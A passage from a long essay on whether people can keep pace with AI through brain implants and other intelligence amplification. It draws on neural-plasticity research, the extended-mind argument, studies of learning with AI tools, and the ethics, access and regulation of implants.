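People born with six fingers on a hand come closer to that. In 2019 Carsten Mehring, Etienne Burdet and colleagues studied two people who each had a fully formed extra finger between the thumb and index finger. They could move it independently, their brains represented it separately, and they could do some jobs with one hand that normally take two. The extra finger did not seem to impair the others. Unlike wearers of the Third Thumb, they didn't have to use their toes to control it. But its muscles and nerves had grown along with the rest of the body.

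In work resembling Vinge's animal proposal, Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. As adults, the ferrets could use that part to respond to light. So a developing brain can put some of its tissue to a very different use if the input changes early enough. But the ferrets gained no new sense, and nobody has shown that an animal raised with a computer link becomes more intelligent.

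Even if the idea worked perfectly, it would be a poor way to keep pace with machines, because the child's brain would organise itself around hardware from the year of the child's birth, which would be out of date by the time the child could read. If the sensitive period had closed by then, the person would face the same problem with the next link as everyone else.

### Learning time against release time

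AI companies now release major models every few months, and the length of task that models can do has been doubling about every four months. Someone who gets a new system every 120 days and needs a week to get used to each one spends about 6 percent of the time catching up. Someone who needs six weeks, as the belt wearers did, spends 35 percent. If a link changed at that pace, an adult brain could probably keep up as long as each change needed only days or weeks of practice.

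Users would struggle to keep up if releases came faster, because nothing suggests that brains will speed up too. Suppose each interval between releases is half the one before: 120 days, then 60, 30 and 15. After less than eight months, the next interval is seven and a half days, and a person who needs a week to learn each release is learning almost all the time. In a hard takeoff of 100 hours, a monkey would barely have time to form its first new activity patterns. This is a serious problem for Moravec's premise about pace.

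A defender can reply that a new AI model doesn't necessarily require a new link. Keyboards have hardly changed in decades, while computers have changed enormously, and T18 types on the standard layout. When the brain's signals drift or engineers replace the hardware, the decoder can do most of the adapting. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) followed two people with implants who imagined the same reaching movements over 1,106 and 871 days. The underlying patterns were stable once software had aligned the recordings from different days, so a decoder should not need retraining from scratch each time. Neuralink's transfer of a decoder between two users also suggests that decoders can be reused.

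The reply works well for cursors and keyboards, but less well for the richer link that Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that the usual decoders adapt by comparing what happened with what the user was trying to do. With a cursor, the software can assume that the user was heading for the target. When the user is still working out what they think about a proof, there is no target to compare with, so the decoder has no error to learn from.

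More importantly, a decoder that does all the adapting leaves the person's own abilities unchanged, whereas a participant's abilities, by definition, grow. A better decoder could make a new model as easy to operate as the old one on the day it came out, but the user would still have to learn what the new model can do, where it tends to go wrong and how its answers fit with what they already know.

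## Whether close users of machines understand more

Someone who works with a machine for years will probably get better results than someone who doesn't. It is less obvious that they will understand more, because some of what looks like their understanding may be in the machine. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave a reason to think that this makes less difference than it seems to: a mind can include things outside the skull. (They listed themselves "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Chalmers was presumably the less convinced of the two.)

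### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, hears the same news, remembers the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They think we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there and walked there instead.

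A notebook counts as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto hardly ever acts without consulting his, can look things up in it easily, and accepts what he reads without question. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail several of these conditions, except for someone who was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting, a description that fits far more people now.

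The argument covers thinking as well as memory. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block in your head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to see whether the block will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagine a brain implant that turns the block as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

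If they are right, intelligence amplification (IA) needs no surgery, and a slow connection is not a major obstacle. They describe a woman called Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. She may take longer to remember where the museum is, but she still believes that it is on 53rd Street.

Understanding is harder to store in a notebook than an address is. Suppose Otto copies a difficult proof into his notebook. He can then look up any line, but having the copy doesn't enable him to explain why the ninth line follows from the eighth.

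A defender could give Otto a chatbot that answers questions about the proof, so that the two can explain it together. Clark and Chalmers regard Otto as the combination of the man and his notebook, so they might well agree that he understands the proof. Moravec would then be right that participants understand the change, but only because anyone who relied heavily enough on a good chatbot would understand whatever it did, and there would be hardly any outsiders left.

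Otto's unquestioning trust in his notebook is also a problem. It makes the notebook more like a memory, but people who understand something can usually tell when a statement about it looks wrong. Inga usually trusts her memory too, but if she suddenly remembered the museum as being in Brooklyn, she would probably notice that this didn't fit with having walked there from Central Park.

### Three tests, taken twice

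Understanding is easier to test than to define. Suppose a machine tells you that a whole number is divisible by 9 whenever its digits add up to a multiple of 9. At least three tests could show whether you understand the rule or just remember it.

- You can explain it. The number 234 is 2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 4. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, that equals 2 × 99 + 3 × 9, which is certainly divisible by 9, plus 2 + 3 + 4. So only the sum of the digits matters.
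- You can apply it to a new case. The same rule must work for 3, because 9 and 99 are also multiples of 3.
- You can notice when it is wrong. If the machine says that the rule works for 7 as well, you should be suspicious, because 9 is not a multiple of 7. The number 16 confirms it: the digits add up to 7, but 7 does not divide 16.

A person closely coupled to a machine should take each test twice, once with the machine and once without it. If they pass only with the machine, the two understand the idea together, but if they also pass without it, the person has absorbed the idea. Passing without the machine is the result to look for, because the participant's own abilities have to grow.

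Clark and Chalmers could object that taking the machine away is like removing part of someone's brain and then complaining that they do badly. This is a fair objection to the first two tests if the machine will always be there. It is weaker against the third, because a machine that has made a mistake may be bad at detecting it, so the user needs some understanding that comes from elsewhere. An examiner could test for this with the machine still connected, by planting errors in its answers and seeing whether the user catches them.

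It will not always be possible to test a person without the machine. Once Moravec's patient has handed his failing brain's work over to the computer, he can no longer be examined apart from it.

### Handing over a task or absorbing an idea

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two ways a computer can help someone think, cognitive outsourcing and cognitive transformation. In outsourcing, the person gives the machine a problem and gets back an answer. In transformation, the person learns new concepts from the machine and goes on to think with them. People did the same with words, maps and algebra long before computers existed. Ashby's amplifier is a clear case of outsourcing, whereas Engelbart aimed for transformation.

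One of their examples is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can describe the letter roughly with 40. To build a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The tool averages each of the 40 numbers across each group, then subtracts the ordinary fonts' averages from the bold fonts' averages. Adding a little of this difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

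A beginner would probably make a letter bold by thickening all its lines, which soon fills in the hole in a capital A. The tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inside of the letter more slowly than the outside, so the hole stays open. Many professional designers do the same because it makes the letter easier to read. The network learned this principle from the examples, without anyone programming it in.

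Carter and Nielsen hope that users will absorb such principles, but a user could move the slider for years, get good-looking letters, and never notice what happens to the hole. They concede that the principle is only implicit in the model and that a better tool would make it explicit. They report no experiment on what users learned. An easy one would be to ask people who have used the tool for a month to draw a bold R by hand, or to say what is wrong with a badly made one.

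### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that experts can absorb a machine's ideas comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network nevertheless represented many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not already have.

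Schut and colleagues used a method similar to the font tool's. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for the line of play AlphaZero chose and for worse lines it had searched. They looked for a way to weight the numbers that gave the chosen line a higher total at every step, using as few of the numbers as possible. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, something the plan seemed to increase. For plans that avoided something, they looked for weights that gave the chosen line a lower total.

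The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did. At these rates, about 17 in 1,000 candidates would pass both steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked through puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They studied the lines AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

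| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 percent to 47 percent.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero's line first sent the bishop further up the board, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and, after solving none of the first four puzzles on this concept, solved two of four new ones.

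The puzzles were new, so this is evidence on the second test, but the experiment did not cover the other two. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not fully capture them. The scoring also could not reveal AlphaZero's mistakes, since a player who found a better move than AlphaZero's would have been marked wrong.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with their machine students, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The grandmasters may have improved only because they realised that the puzzles called for odd-looking moves, though players this good look for such moves anyway. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain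 was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift that average) of 0.12. That seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 given how the 13 results divided. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error suggests.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes one of the failures. The concept involved taking control of space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle but rejected it because Black could then try to hold on to the extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they had learned the idea but did not yet trust it.

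A study of four experts in one game cannot show that people in general will keep up with machines. The four were among the people most able to learn, and the researchers had selected concepts that another machine could learn from examples. But the result counts against a strict event horizon, because after studying a dozen or so positions, the experts could use some ideas that the best human players had mostly missed.

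It also suggests that close use is not enough. World champions have worked with strong chess programs for years, yet these four at first solved only a quarter of the puzzles. They improved after a research team extracted the concepts from the network and turned them into lessons. A participant might therefore need instruction as much as a faster connection.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

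Most people get far less carefully prepared help from their machines. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested how looking things up online affects people's opinion of their own knowledge. Some participants searched for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even though nothing they had looked up would help with the new questions.

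Fisher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations over nine experiments. According to their summary, quoted by the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when they controlled for the time people spent and the content they saw, and general overconfidence did not explain it. The blog also reports that the effect appeared even when the search found nothing. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, so they seem to have thought the extra knowledge was in their heads.

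*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four further experiments, in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. Both groups had the same information, so something about searching seems to raise confidence.

These experiments measured confidence, and an overconfident person can still have learned something. They also looked at ratings made soon after a search, which may not apply to someone who has used the same tool for ten years. But they bear directly on how to interpret a participant's claim that everything is clear.

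### Programmers with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured understanding itself in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A random half had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. They then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, work out what a piece of code did, and find errors. The quiz therefore covered much of the first and third tests.

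The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when a machine writes the code. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

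Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to work out what caused them. The typical programmer in that group hit three errors, while the typical user of the assistant hit one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz covered.

The average conceals very different ways of using the same assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of its users into six groups:

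| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find errors and check their work | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

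The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant, so using AI did not by itself prevent people from learning. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked good questions might have learned the most anyway. The groups are also too small to support firm conclusions, and the 86 percent score comes from only two people.

The experiment was a single session of about an hour with a chatbot that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that do more of the work unasked to leave people with even less understanding, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. They also cite earlier research in which consultants with no technical background did better at data science with AI but lost that advantage without it. Those researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

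Researchers repeating such tests may struggle to find participants who will work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and record participants' screens.

### Whether AI users know what they don't know

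The programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, although Fisher's results might lead you to expect them to overrate what they had learned. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

This is encouraging, but they gave these ratings after the quiz, when they had just failed to answer questions about Trio without an assistant. Fisher told NPR in *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015) that people don't notice the flaws in their explanations "until they encounter the gaps", and the quiz would have shown these programmers their gaps. It would be useful to know how they would have rated themselves before the quiz.

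Other recent studies have found that AI users misjudge how well they are doing. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own scores. That is a bad sign for close users of machines, who would presumably know a great deal about AI.

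In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' misjudgement may last longer, because better models do not obviously improve people's sense of how their work is going.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. They did not think they had learned less.

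### When the user stops noticing the interface

Engineers usually aim for transparent interfaces, which are good for moving a cursor or typing a sentence but have a drawback for understanding. Fisher told NPR that online answers are so easy to get that "we are not forced to face our own ignorance and ask for help". When you have to walk to a library, you know that the answer came from there, but it is much harder to tell where an answer came from if it arrives as quickly as a memory and feels like one.

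Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of Otto's mind if it is always there, he can use it without effort, and he believes what it says. The better the notebook meets these conditions, the harder it becomes for Otto to say which things he would still know if he lost it. He can at least see himself turning the pages, whereas someone using an ideal link to a computer would have no such sign that they were looking something up.

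So a participant's report that everything is clear would be weak evidence of understanding, even if the machine never tampered with anyone's feelings. Someone who had absorbed an idea and someone who merely had very fast access to it could both sincerely report that it was clear.

The best reply is that designers can build interfaces that teach. Carter and Nielsen argue that the most valuable interfaces often feel strange at first because they show people relationships that are new to them. For example, when the physicist Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of how light and matter interact in 1948, he mystified his audience. Physicists preferred a rival method that looked more familiar, but as they learned to use the diagrams, they came to see them as the more powerful tool. The diagrams eventually became almost effortless to use, but only after physicists had worked to learn what they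 meant.

There is some evidence for this reply. In the Turkish trial, another group used a chatbot that gave hints, prepared with teachers' help, instead of answers. These students did 127 percent better in practice than those without AI and about as well in the exam, so the redesign prevented the harm but did not increase learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, reports that physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time.

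These tutors used lessons that people had designed to teach things people already understood well. Participants in a rapid change would need to learn things that no human teacher knew, and a person or machine would have to write the lessons. Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn such things in chess, but it took a team of researchers to teach 13 concepts to four people.

All of these experiments used screens, chessboards or keyboards. Implants like T15's would probably not change the results much, because the user still reads the answers on a screen. If a link delivered answers directly into the brain, users might find it much harder to tell them from their own thoughts. Such a link could also teach much better if it could detect confusion before the user noticed it, and slow down.

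Learning from a machine also takes longer than letting it do the work. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the people who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes. The two who then asked it about the code took 24 minutes, about a quarter longer, and scored more than twice as high. If the difference is similar in general, people in a soft takeoff would easily have time to learn as they go. In a race against someone who didn't stop to ask questions, they would be tempted to skip the learning, and for a while their results would look just as good.

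## Who would be able to take part

People who skip the learning to win a race will leave the others behind sooner. Vinge worried about that gap from the start, writing in 1993 that intelligence amplification (IA) for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He credited the point to an informal reviewer in the version he prepared for NASA. By 2008 he had softened a little. He told Orban that part of society might absorb immense changes and then move away from the rest. He found this very unsettling but not necessarily a disaster, because people who were getting smarter would probably be more benign than most past elites.

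He didn't tell Orban why. The closest thing to a reason is a 1993 remark that competition no longer has to be deadly, because losers today copy the winners' tricks and end up working in the winners' enterprises. The remark is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that the winners have some use for the losers.

Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and science-fiction writer, predicted that "most of humanity won't take part". His comment was written for Hanson's 1998 collection, and Nielsen (1998) quoted it in full in a post called *Singularity*. Benford expected a "resistive term", meaning ordinary problems such as breakdowns and power failures, to slow down those who did take part. For example, a quantity *x* that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *x*² becomes infinite after one unit of time, but if you subtract a resistance of *x*³/1,000 from the growth rate, it levels off at 1,000. He thought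 people who had gone beyond everyone else's view would still have to deal with the rest of us to get food, electricity and protection from "outraged humanity". Vinge replied that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the "stay-behinds".

Benford is clearly right about people with implants, at least at first, because they need surgeons, spare parts and food. Vinge's answer is more plausible for machines that can run factories without help. The difference matters to outsiders because they can bargain if the participants depend on them.

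Finney (1998) worried about "social shear", in which some people would push forward as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. In a solid, shear happens when one layer slides past another, and Finney added that it often ends catastrophically. Hanson answered that economic growth had been like this for a long time, since there had always been more new ideas than people could use.

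Hanson was right about the past, but the same delay does more damage when growth is faster. Suppose a tool reaches the slower half of society five years late. Their version would be about 70 percent as powerful as everyone else's if the tool's power doubles every ten years, but only about 3 percent as powerful if it doubles every year. The slower half would not necessarily live in poorer countries. Vinge thought something like a third world might spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block".

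### Whether people should go first

Mike Gannis's worry about the violence that evolution left in people depends on two claims: that greater intelligence would not remove it, and that engineers could leave it out of a mind they built from nothing. Vinge had conceded much the same in 1993, when he wrote that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

The second claim is the weaker one. Engineers could leave the violence out, but today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of it. Evolution also gave people affection for their children and a reluctance to hurt strangers at close range, and engineers would have to build in something equivalent. Gannis's argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that a very well-designed machine is preferable to an ordinary person.

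Vinge had answered Gannis by calling for public research and wide access, and he expanded on both in 2008. He told Orban that suppressing a technology almost never works and usually leaves it with elites or the military. He said suppression also leaves the planning to self-appointed experts, who are "often self-selected for incompetence". He preferred to rely on the hundreds of millions of people then on the internet, because he thought almost all of them had goodwill and that together they were wiser than any elite.

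Much depends on how many people "almost all" leaves out. If one person in 100,000 would use superhuman abilities for mass murder, a randomly chosen elite of 1,000 would have a 99 percent chance of including no such person, while a billion users would include about 10,000. Vinge could reply that nobody chooses elites at random, and that people who fight their way into one may be more dangerous than average. The rest of the billion could also defend themselves. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the new abilities make attack or defence easier, which nobody knows.

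### Who can get an implant now

The first participants qualify mainly by being severely ill or injured, not by belonging to an elite. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong report in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* that only hundreds of people have received brain-computer interface implants. Neuralink's first US trial, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah, takes people aged 22 to 75 who have had severe quadriplegia for at least a year, can communicate in English and have a stable caregiver. The trial does not accept healthy volunteers.

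Some of these conditions have little to do with medical need. A trial of the Connexus implant, listed by UC Davis, also requires volunteers to have a care partner and live within four hours of a study site. A paralysed person who lives alone may therefore not qualify, however much they need an implant. The minimum age for Neuralink's trials varies slightly by country. It is 18 in Britain, according to TrialX's *GB-PRIME*, and 19 in Canada, according to TrialX's *CAN-PRIME*.

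Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, shows why somebody in his position might accept surgery that others would refuse. His family was not well off, and he felt that he took resources and gave nothing back. Vance writes that Arbaugh did not particularly mind having his skull opened, though he worried about what a bad outcome would do to his mother. He went ahead even though the company's later implants would be better, partly because the experiment might help other people.

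China was the first country to let a company sell an invasive brain-computer interface for routine use. Its regulator approved NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, in March 2026. NEO's eight sensors sit on the membrane that covers the brain and detect when the user intends to move a hand. A robotic glove then closes the hand. According to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), users must be between 18 and 60, have a particular range of spinal injuries in the neck, and be unable to grasp things but still have some movement in the upper arm. Neuracle had tested NEO on 32 patients, and surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one in July, as China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported.

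This is a real change in access, but a person who buys NEO gets back some use of a hand, not anything like the growth on Moravec's curve.

### Price, supply and willingness

Cost could become the main obstacle once more patients qualify. DIGITIMES's *中國侵入式BCI率先商用 硬體控制能力與付費門檻成普及關鍵* (2026) identifies cost and how well the implants control other hardware as the two most important factors for wider use in China. Chinese authorities prepared for the cost problem unusually early. Dhawan (2026), in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, reports that the national insurance agency gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of approval because it had created the pricing category a year before. Hubei province had already set a fee of 6,552 yuan, roughly $900, for the operation to implant an invasive BCI in March 2025.

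A billing code sets out how a hospital charges for something, but it doesn't mean that public insurance will pay. Private cover is also limited. China Daily mentions that NEO is already included in commercial health insurance, but Yicai Global's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* (2026) describes such insurance as exploratory. Its example is an accident policy for the surgery. Such policies normally pay when an operation goes wrong, so they don't help someone who can't afford the operation.

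Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Neuralink, a US company, had told investors it hoped to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031 and assumed about $50,000 for each operation. That would be far more people than the company implants now, but still a tiny share of the population.

The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about a chip implant that would help healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. About 20 percent said they would want one and 78 percent said no. Only 13 percent thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56 percent thought it would be bad. Yet 77 percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, so people objected mainly to enhancement.

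This is still one of the best surveys on the question, but it came before ChatGPT and Neuralink's first patient, and opinions may have moved in either direction. It is also easier to say yes in a survey than to agree to surgery. Even so, 20 percent of American adults is more than 50 million people. At 20,000 operations a year, Neuralink would need about 2,600 years to operate on them all. Unless somebody builds a device that needs no surgery, there will be far fewer implants than volunteers, and the company or its richest customers will decide who goes first.

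IA without implants is open to far more people. Hundreds of millions already use chatbots, many of them for free. Access is still unequal between users of free and paid versions, and people who use the tools to learn benefit more than those who use them to avoid learning. Schools and libraries can help narrow both gaps, whereas access to implants depends on neurosurgeons.

### Pressure from armies and employers

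Armies have a strong reason to want interfaces for healthy people as well as patients. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme to develop interfaces for able-bodied service members, for tasks such as controlling drones and defending computer networks. The programme avoided surgery, which is hard to justify for healthy soldiers.

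Consent is difficult in the military even when the enhancement is only a pill. The US Air Force has given some pilots dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, to keep them awake on long missions. Pilots signed a form stating that the drug was voluntary, but that a commander could declare a pilot who refused it unfit for the mission. A soldier offered an interface might likewise have to choose between the device and the job, and a device is harder to stop using than a pill.

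Civilian employers could apply the same pressure without ordering anyone to use an interface. If an interface made lawyers twice as fast, a firm could set deadlines that only lawyers who used one could meet. In Pew's survey, about 60 percent of respondents expected most people to feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common, and 57 percent expected the gap between rich and poor to grow.

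Governments may feel the pressure too. China's latest five-year plan presents BCI as a possible source of economic growth, and in 2025 seven government bodies set out a plan for key technical breakthroughs by 2027. Dhawan calculates that China's fast-track route approved innovative devices in an average of 180 days in 2024, while the nearest American equivalent takes just over 300 at best. So far these programmes are about medicine and industry. But a government that believed enhancement would decide its place in the world would find it hard to leave the choice to individuals, and rival governments would notice if it intervened.

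### Augmenting children

Age could be a harder barrier than money. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI efforts, said on the *Shawn Ryan Show* in June 2025 that he wanted to wait to have children until Neuralink or something like it worked. He argued that the brain is most adaptable in the first seven years of life, so a child who grew up with an interface would use it as part of the brain in a way that an adult never could.

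Evidence from cochlear implants gives this some support, at least for a sense that the brain is already prepared to process. Wang's best answer on consent also comes from these implants. A baby can't agree to surgery, but deaf children who wait until they can decide for themselves will probably benefit much less from the device. Parents who wait are therefore also making a choice with permanent effects.

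The comparison is weaker for a healthy child. A deaf child gets access to speech that most people around them already use, though many deaf people object to treating deafness as a defect at all. The parents of a child who can already hear and see would be accepting the risks of brain surgery for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off choices the child could make as an adult. An interface that shaped the developing brain would be almost impossible to undo, because switching it off in adulthood would not give the person the brain they would have developed without it.

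Wang's idea is also bleak for everyone already alive. If only children who grow up with a link can use it fully, then Moravec was too old to follow his curve, and Wang is too old as well. Parents would have made the choice for every participant.

### When the maker stops support

Adults can more easily consent to an operation than to depending on a company for decades. More than 350 people received the Argus II, an implant that restored crude vision to people with a retinal disease. It cost about $150,000, excluding surgery and training. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year. In 2022, the magazine IEEE Spectrum found users whose devices nobody would repair, including Terry Byland, who said he was fine as long as nothing went wrong.

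Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant that worked. The implant, which she received in a trial, monitored her brain activity and warned her of coming seizures. She told the researcher Frederic Gilbert that she and the device had become one. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant, offering to remortgage their house. The company refused, and she was the last person in the trial to have hers removed.

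Leggett is probably the closest example we have of a participant who had to leave. Her device had only made her confident enough to leave the house without worrying about a seizure, yet she grieved for it for years. Somebody who relied on an interface for half of their memory or reasoning would have far more to lose, and would be in a poor position to negotiate the next year's price with the company.

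Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) asks volunteers to commit to about six years, which is long for a trial. But a user who got an implant at 25 might need support for 50 years, longer than most technology companies last. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for repairs and removals, and to hand over their designs and software if they close. Someone else could then repair the implants, although these rules would not keep them up to date.

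### What the rules cover

Most new laws on neurotechnology protect data from the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 the country's Supreme Court applied this to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for reading brain signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought one. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the product. The case was important for privacy, but it did not involve enhancement.

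In the United States, Colorado and California likewise extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In September 2025, three senators introduced the MIND Act, a federal bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to govern such data. None of these measures governs who may have an implant.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, goes further. It advises against non-therapeutic uses in children and young people, which would cover Wang's plan. It also warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity and calls for explicit consent. But it is not binding on governments.

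IBTimes UK reports that no global framework governs elective brain implants in healthy people. Some national and regional rules do reach them, though:

- In the United States, the legal definition of a medical device includes anything intended to affect "any function of the body", so the FDA's powers would extend to an implant for enhancement. A company would need its permission even to run a trial.
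- The European Union regulates equipment that stimulates the brain from outside the skull even when it has no medical purpose. In 2022 it put such equipment in its highest risk class.
- Chinese ethics guidelines from February 2024 allow researchers to explore enhancement "to a certain extent", with strict regulation and a clear benefit.

The American rules have a large gap. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, doctors can generally use it for others, although the company may not advertise those uses. If Neuralink got approval to treat paralysis, a willing surgeon might be able to give the same implant to a healthy customer. Hospitals and insurers would probably object, but that is a weak safeguard against somebody rich and determined. Rules that cover only the safety of each device also don't address the effects on people who don't have one.

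### Open to all, restricted or optional

The best argument for broad access is that enhanced people with different interests could check one another's claims. If only a few people can follow what the machines are doing, everyone else has to take their word for it. This version of Vinge's argument about the wisdom of humanity doesn't require participants to be nicer than anyone else.

Vinge's purpose requires the people who take part to stay different from one another. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* lists "mental monoculture" among the common worries about enhancement. A billion people using one company's interface might make the same mistakes at the same time, and the company could influence all of them. Broad access through several competing systems would serve Vinge's purpose much better than a free implant from a monopoly.

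There is also a good argument for restricting implants that doesn't depend on thinking enhancement is wrong. Suppose two people compete for a job worth 10 points, and the price and risks of an implant amount to a loss of 2 points. Without implants, each has an even chance of getting the job, worth 5 points on average. If only one gets an implant, that person wins the job and ends up with 8 points, while the other gets nothing. If both get one, the chances are even again, and each averages 3 points. Each does better by getting an implant whatever the other does, so both get one and end up worse off than if implants had not been allowed.

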